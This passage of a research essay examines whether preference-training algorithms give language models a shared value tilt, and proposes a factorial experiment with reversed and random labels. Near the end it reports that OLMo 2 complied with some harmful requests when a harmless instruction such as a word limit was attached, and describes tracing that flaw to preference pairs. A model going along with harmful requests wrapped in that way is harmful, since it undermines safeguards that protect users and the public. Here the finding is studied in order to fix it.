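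The best evidence that models' values differ by developer is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). It had models describe well-known political figures in six languages and found that models from different regions evaluated them differently. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models meant for international users differed from those meant for domestic users, so a developer's nationality is only a rough guide to its data, raters and guidelines. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models put more weight on care and fairness than Americans do, but that the amount varied systematically by developer.

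These findings are compatible if developers share general moral leanings and differ mainly on particular countries and politicians, where government rules and commercial interests have the most direct influence.

### What could cause a shared lean

Comparing released models can't show whether a common algorithm causes a common lean, because nearly all of them use similar algorithms. A researcher would need some models trained with a substantially different algorithm, with the other inputs held constant. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) calls the similarity of models' answers a structural consequence of how developers now build them. But it lists overlapping fine-tuning as a cause alongside shared architecture and training objectives, so it doesn't isolate the algorithm either.

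The simplest alternative explanation is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English, and every developer needs as much text as it can get. If shared text is the cause, the lean should already be present in base models from different countries, and Elbouanani and colleagues found that it was. They also found that prompting models in Chinese or Russian did not make them more favourable to China or Russia. One Canadian model trained on translated English data had biases as strong in other languages as in English.

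Developers also train models on one another's outputs. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with GPT models, and DeepSeek's model has reportedly generated text identifying itself as GPT-4. A model trained this way can acquire the original model's values along with its skills, as Bhatia and colleagues' models acquired refusals from GPT-3.5. Ten models could therefore look like ten independent cases when several were trained on outputs from the same source. This does not explain why the original model leans as it does, though, and an allegation about one company is weak evidence about other Chinese developers.

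A third possibility is that developers have adopted similar rules. Most train their models to be harmless, and the moral questionnaire measures concern about harm. Haslett and colleagues point out that this alone could make models resemble Americans, who rated the harm items highest, while Chinese participants rated them only average. New raters following the same rule might then produce the same tilt. That tilt would come from the written principles, even though it would look the same in every country.

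These causes can also reinforce one another. Christian and colleagues showed in controlled swaps that a reward model can keep its starting model's lean, so a preference learned from English text could influence later training. On some economic questions, models might share a lean because the evidence supports it, or because of the association Fulay and colleagues found between truthfulness data and left-leaning statements.

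### Answers that change with the question

The test itself can also make models appear to share a value tilt. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) asked models to represent the values of different countries and found that nearly all their answers were near the middle of the scale. Models that answer this way will resemble each other and seem closest to whichever population gives moderate answers, even if they have no particular tilt toward that population's values.

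Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the survey. A ranking of models by how closely their answers match a country's could therefore depend on option order or reply format.

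Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. When the model had to prefer saving people in one of two countries, it seemed to rank 11 countries. When it could choose "no preference", it did so for every pair. GPT-4o could still favour some countries in practice if it has only learned to declare neutrality. But the result matters for Bladon and Bent's test, which never allowed a neutral answer, even after written reasoning.

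The same problem affects political tests. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied a popular questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian axes. Models gave different answers when the researchers stopped forcing them to pick an option, reworded a statement, or let them answer at length. In Haller and colleagues' study, rewording a question moved the measured bias of Llama's 70B chat model by about 26 points without the politicians' earlier answers and about 15 with them.

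Some researchers trust the measured direction of a model's political bias more than its measured size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the same questionnaire by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many similar tests. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared an abstract questionnaire with concrete policy decisions and found that the lean depends on which one researchers use. These findings are compatible, because models may lean the same way on different questionnaires and still lean differently on specific decisions.

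*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a similar split between statements and choices. The values that ten models professed correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices in everyday dilemmas, though the correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. The models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more between every pair, including pairs with Chinese models, but the average choices of 47 human participants also correlated with the models' at 0.99. Because nearly everyone agrees on this test, it can't reveal a tilt that is peculiar to models.

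The way a model's answer letter is scored can change a study's conclusion. Yi's chat model often opens its answer with a bracket, so a program that reads only the first symbol often misses the letter it chose. Before Bladon and Bent corrected for this, Yi seemed to have moved towards China. Without the correction, all seven models would have appeared to move in their makers' direction, and the p-value would have been 0.016 instead of 0.125.

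## How an experiment could separate the two claims

Comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Researchers who train their own models can run a factorial experiment, in which they train one model for each combination of the ingredients being tested. This shows what each ingredient does and whether its effect depends on the others.

### The design

To study the conflict between individual freedom and family duty, researchers could combine the following.

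| Ingredient | Versions |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Three pretrained models from different developers, fine-tuned on the same example answers |
| Judges | Raters who mostly favour freedom and raters who mostly favour duty, or two constitutions that differ in the same way |
| Candidate responses | Ordinary samples from one model, and sets written to include both values |
| Algorithm | PPO, DPO and SimPO |
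| Labels | As the judges gave them, and reversed |

Running each of the 72 combinations with five random seeds would take 360 training runs. Itzhak et al. and Murthy et al. have run smaller crossed designs, but neither reversed preference labels.

If the input claim is right, the tilt will follow the judges or the constitution, whichever algorithm is used to train the model. If the structural claim about content is right, at least one algorithm will push models towards freedom with both groups of judges, every starting model and both sets of labels.

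The distributional version predicts interactions, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, an algorithm that amplifies the majority preference would move a model towards freedom if most of its judges favour freedom, and towards duty if most favour duty. Its average effect across two such groups of judges can be zero, even though it makes the two groups' models differ more. Similarly, an algorithm that favours common answers would push each starting model further in the direction it already leaned.

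How much the judges matter can also depend on the candidate responses. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the judges will make little difference with ordinary candidates but a large difference with mixed sets.

### Why the algorithm has no fixed share

If the algorithm's effect on the tilt depends strongly on the raters, no single percentage of the tilt can be attributed to the algorithm. In an invented example, the reference model is balanced and researchers compare beta values of 1 and 0.2 in two studies, each with two groups of raters. In the first study, the groups favour freedom with log-odds of 0.4 and −0.4, or about 60% and 40% of votes. In the second, the log-odds are 0.4 and 0.8, or about 60% and 69%. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, lowering beta from 1 to 0.2 leaves the trained models' average log-odds at 0 in the first study but raises the average from 0.6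 to 3 in the second.

| | Raters at 0.4 and −0.4 | Raters at 0.4 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds after training, beta 1 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Log-odds after training, beta 0.2 | 2 and −2 | 2 and 4 |
| Share of variance from beta | 0% | 73% |
| Share from raters | 69% | 18% |
| Share from their interaction | 31% | 8% |

The algorithm works the same way in both studies, but it accounts for none of the variation between models in one and nearly three quarters in the other. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin made this objection to dividing human differences into genetic and environmental shares. *Diversity and its causes*, an essay on his work, explains that the shares depend on which genes and environments are present in the population studied.

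Without an interaction, changing the algorithm would shift the log-odds by the same amount whoever the raters were, and that shift would fairly measure the algorithm's effect. If there is an interaction, researchers should report the log-odds for each combination of algorithm and raters instead of a single percentage.

### What label reversal leaves unchanged

For each combination, researchers need three measurements of how strongly a model favours freedom over duty. Let L₀ be the log-odds of the reference model, L₊ the log-odds after training on the original labels, and L₋ the log-odds after training on the reversed labels. Then

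effect of the labels = (L₊ − L₋) / 2

part that reversal leaves unchanged = (L₊ + L₋) / 2

remainder = (L₊ + L₋) / 2 − L₀

In the ideal case, as shown earlier, the reward gap cancels and the average of the two runs is L₀, so the remainder is zero. A nonzero remainder means that something besides the labels pushed the model the same way in both runs, so it may reflect a structural tilt.

The table gives three invented results for two starting models, P and Q. Positive numbers mean a tilt towards freedom, and the effect of the labels is 2.0 in every row.

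| Result | Starting model | L₀ | L₊ | L₋ | Average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remainder | P | −1.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| No remainder | Q | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remainder follows the starting model | P | −1.0 | 0.4 | −3.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Remainder follows the starting model | Q | 0.5 | 3.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Same remainder for both | P | −1.0 | 1.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
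| Same remainder for both | Q | 0.5 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

If there is no remainder, the models still lean differently after training, but the labels and starting models fully explain the difference. In the next pair of rows, training strengthens each model's initial lean. This would support the distributional version of the structural claim, since the same algorithm pushes P towards duty and Q towards freedom. In the last pair, training pushes both models towards freedom by the same amount, although P initially leaned towards duty. Only this pattern would support a content tilt, and only if it also appeared with other starting models and passed the checks described below.

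A remainder of zero doesn't rule out a contribution from the algorithm, because a small beta amplifies the raters' majority view equally, whichever way it leans. If the raters' own log-odds were 0.4, a label effect of 2.0 would mean that training had multiplied their lean by five. Researchers should therefore calculate the remainder and also compare the label effect with the raters' actual split.

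Replacing one group of raters with another can't substitute for label reversal, because both groups may share a bias. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a version of DPO that corrects for raters' biases, finds that votes determine each rater's bias only relative to the other raters'. Reversing the labels also reverses any bias that all the raters share, so the calculation correctly attributes that bias to the labels.

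### Training on random labels

Another way to look for a remainder is to assign labels by coin toss. These labels favour neither value, so the ideal trained model keeps the reference model's log-odds. Any consistent change must come from something other than the labels. Researchers have already tried this with mathematics problems and got a surprising result, whose cause they dispute.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. Random rewards raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. They attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much an update can raise a token's probability relative to its current value. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points,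 while one at 5% can gain only one. Clipping could therefore strengthen habits the model learned in pretraining, which would be a distributional tilt.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this bias is too small to teach a model anything useful. They find that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but that less variety alone doesn't improve its score. They also report gains from random rewards in other model families.

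A third explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, isolated the effect of the starting model. They compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more selective data. Each version wrote a set of answers, and both versions trained on each set with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs per set. On the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On the later version's answers,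 the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points.

Training can therefore change a model even without informative labels, and the size of the change can depend on the starting model. But all these studies measured mathematical accuracy, where higher is better, and none of them shows that random labels would move a model towards freedom or duty. Repeating them with questions about values would add little to the cost of the factorial experiment.

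The results of Mao and colleagues also show how heavily an outcome can depend on the seed. In the group of 16 runs with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run rose from 13.5% to 80%, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average. A study with five seeds could easily have missed the effect or greatly exaggerated it. Even averaging over seeds may not be enough. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged cognitive-bias scores over three seeds, the averages correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the original models they were trying to reproduce. Researchers should measure the variation between seeds in a pilot study before deciding how many runs they need.

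### Ruling out other causes of a remainder

The reward model is the most likely source of a false positive. Christian and colleagues showed that a reward model can inherit a lean from the model it is built on. Reversing the labels doesn't reverse that lean, so an inherited reward gap of d produces a remainder of d/beta. At a beta of 0.1, a gap of only 0.07 would produce the remainder of 0.7 in the last two rows of the table. If every PPO run used reward models built on Llama, the same remainder could appear for every starting model and look like a content tilt in PPO.

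Researchers can guard against this by building reward models on several starting models and combining each with every language model. They can also train two reward models from the same starting model, one on the original labels and one on reversed labels. If freedom leads by 0.47 in the first and duty leads by 0.33 in the second, the average, 0.07 in favour of freedom, is the lean inherited from the starting model.

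Comparing PPO with DPO, which has no separate reward model, is less decisive. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models and language models from the same starting models on the same 1,000 pairs. None of the language models preferred harmful answers nearly as much as the reward models did, although the paper had to measure that preference differently in the two kinds of model. A difference between PPO and DPO could therefore come from what a reward model learns rather than from how PPO uses its scores.

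Uneven scores can also produce a remainder, even under the ideal objective. In the earlier example, it is 4.3 in favour of staying near the parent at a beta of 0.1. Researchers should therefore check how widely the rewards vary on each side and repeat the experiment with different answers. If the remainder changes direction when the other side has the more uneven scores, the algorithm is reacting to the spread of the scores, not to family duty.

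The answers on the two sides should also be equally good, so that reversing the labels doesn't weaken the signal. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites evidence that preference labels in existing datasets correlate with answer length. It describes an attempt to correct for such features by adding pairs in which the answer with the feature loses. For a value test, researchers could ask people who hold each view to write a defence of it, then match the answers for length and have both sides rate their quality.

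Researchers should reverse only the pairs that set the values under study against each other. Reversing the labels of an ordinary dataset would also teach the model to prefer worse writing and reasoning. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study of OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) switched the labels of 30,000 randomly chosen preference pairs, about 8% of the total, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 68.5%.

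A fair comparison of algorithms must also account for how far each one moves the model from the reference model. The same beta does not produce the same distance under different algorithms, and Bhatia and colleagues used very different learning rates for DPO and the other two methods. Researchers can save copies throughout training and compare those with the same KL divergence from the reference model. But this divergence also includes changes in style, so they should separately compare copies in which the labels have had the same effect on the value being tested.

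A remainder may also mean that one run is learning more slowly. If the original labels have shifted the log-odds by 2.0 and the reversed labels by only 1.4 when training stops, the remainder is 0.3. It would disappear if the slower run caught up, so researchers should check whether it persists after both runs have levelled off.

The design should include a starting model with no lean between the two values. Researchers could produce one by fine-tuning a pretrained model on equal numbers of answers for freedom and duty. They could then make two more versions of the same pretrained model, one leaning toward each value. If the remainder changes sign with the starting lean, the algorithm is strengthening existing leans. If it has the same sign in all three versions, a content tilt becomes more plausible, although all three could share a lean from pretraining that the test of their answers did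 not detect.

### Measuring the lean

Log-odds are hard to measure when a model almost always gives one answer. With 400 independent answers, the standard error is about 0.1 if the model chooses freedom half the time, but about 0.36 if it chooses it 2% of the time. Unanimous labels, such as those Bhatia and colleagues used, push models towards these extremes. Labels that split 60 to 40, with a beta that isn't too small, would keep the results in a range where researchers can detect a modest remainder. Five answers to the same question provide less information than five answers to different questions, so researchers need many questions as well as many answers.

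Researchers should also measure the lean in several ways. They could have a model give open-ended advice, choose between two options shown in both orders, and act on a user's behalf in a simulated task. A remainder that appears only when the model has to answer A or B may come from the test's format. The options should include a neutral answer, and researchers should report any rise in neutral answers separately, because the log-odds compare only freedom with duty. If another model judges the answers, people from both sides of the conflict should check how it classifies them.

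### Changing the form of feedback

Reversing the labels can't reveal that they fail to record a value. A second part of the experiment would therefore keep the same kinds of rater, prompts and candidate responses but change what the raters do.

| Form of feedback | Raters' task | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparison | Choose the better of two answers | The usual method, for comparison |
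| Ranking | Order four answers, say how far apart they are, and mark any they cannot compare | Strength of feeling and incommensurable values |
| Group judgement | Discuss the case and agree on a mix of answers for 20 different users | Fairness across many answers |
| Delayed judgement | Judge the advice again after a month, or after someone has followed it | Regret and slow consequences |

Researchers would assign raters to these tasks at random and train every model with the same algorithm on the same amount of feedback. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, so the models trained on rankings would otherwise have far more data. The algorithm must also be able to use the new information. If researchers reduce every group's judgement to one winning answer, they discard the mix that the group agreed on.

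If the tilt comes only from the raters' values, similar raters should produce similar models whichever task they perform. If the tilt changes with the task, replacing the raters but still asking for single comparisons would have left part of it in place. For example, group judgements might produce a model that recommends the job abroad to some users and staying near the parent to others, while single comparisons might produce one that nearly always recommends the job.

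A change in the tilt could also mean that the task changed the raters' minds. People may come to agree with one another during a discussion, and someone who has followed a piece of advice may want to justify it. The raters should therefore repeat some single comparisons afterwards. If those choices have changed, the raters' opinions have changed as well as the form of their feedback. With delayed judgements, some people also drop out, and those who regret the advice may be more or less likely to do so.

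### What researchers can run now

Much of the experiment could be done with open models. Bhatia and colleagues have published their code and data, including the prompts with opposed answers. They trained their smaller models on four Nvidia H100 chips and the 8-billion-parameter models on eight. Xiao and Aranguri put the price of an H100 at $2.50 an hour.

A rough budget for the 360 runs depends on guesses about how long each one takes. If a DPO or SimPO run on 10,000 pairs takes eight chips one hour, it costs $20. PPO also has to generate new answers throughout training, so a run might take ten hours and cost $200. The 240 DPO and SimPO runs would then cost $4,800 and the 120 PPO runs $24,000. Training a separate reward model for each PPO run would add $2,400 in total. If two groups of raters each judged 10,000 pairs from each of the two sets of candidates, they would make 40,000 judgements,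 which would cost $10,000 at one minute each and $15 an hour. Reversing the labels needs no new judgements.

The total is about $41,000, though failed runs, evaluation and extra seeds could make it several times higher. On the same assumptions, a pilot with three starting models, DPO and SimPO, both sets of labels and ten seeds would need 120 runs and cost about $2,400. LoRA would make training cheaper, as it did for Itzhak and colleagues, but some runs should train the whole model in case LoRA preserves more of the starting model's lean.

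Researchers can also start from an existing tilt and look for the data behind it. Xiao and Aranguri did this for a safety problem in OLMo 2. After DPO, the model obeyed some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between harmful and harmless answers, then searched 378,341 preference pairs for those in which it differed in the same direction between the preferred and rejected answers. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30.

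To test whether these pairs caused the problem, the researchers retrained the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked ones. The rate of harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 2.9%. Switching those pairs' labels instead of removing them cut the rate to 1.7%. But switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs also cut it, to 5.0%, so some of the improvement from switching didn't depend on which pairs were chosen.

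Twenty models had written the candidate responses, and removing every pair linked to the four that contributed most to the problem reduced the rate to 1.2% in the best version. The same method could search for pairs that push a model towards freedom. If removing them eliminated the tilt while removing random pairs did not, the data would be the likely cause. If the tilt remained, the algorithm might be the cause, but the search might also have missed some relevant pairs, or the tilt might come from an earlier stage.

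Xiao and Aranguri describe OLMo as the only recent, competitive open model family that releases the post-training data and intermediate copies needed for this work. Experiments on OLMo can show what an algorithm does to that model, but Mao and colleagues' results suggest its effects would differ in other starting models. Outsiders can't calculate the remainder for a commercial model such as Claude or GPT, because they don't have its reference model or preference data.

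Only the developers can run the test with their own raters, guidelines and full-size models, but they could report the result without publishing any of these. For each value conflict, a developer could release the log-odds of the reference model, a copy trained with the original labels and a copy trained with the relevant labels reversed, along with the variation between seeds.
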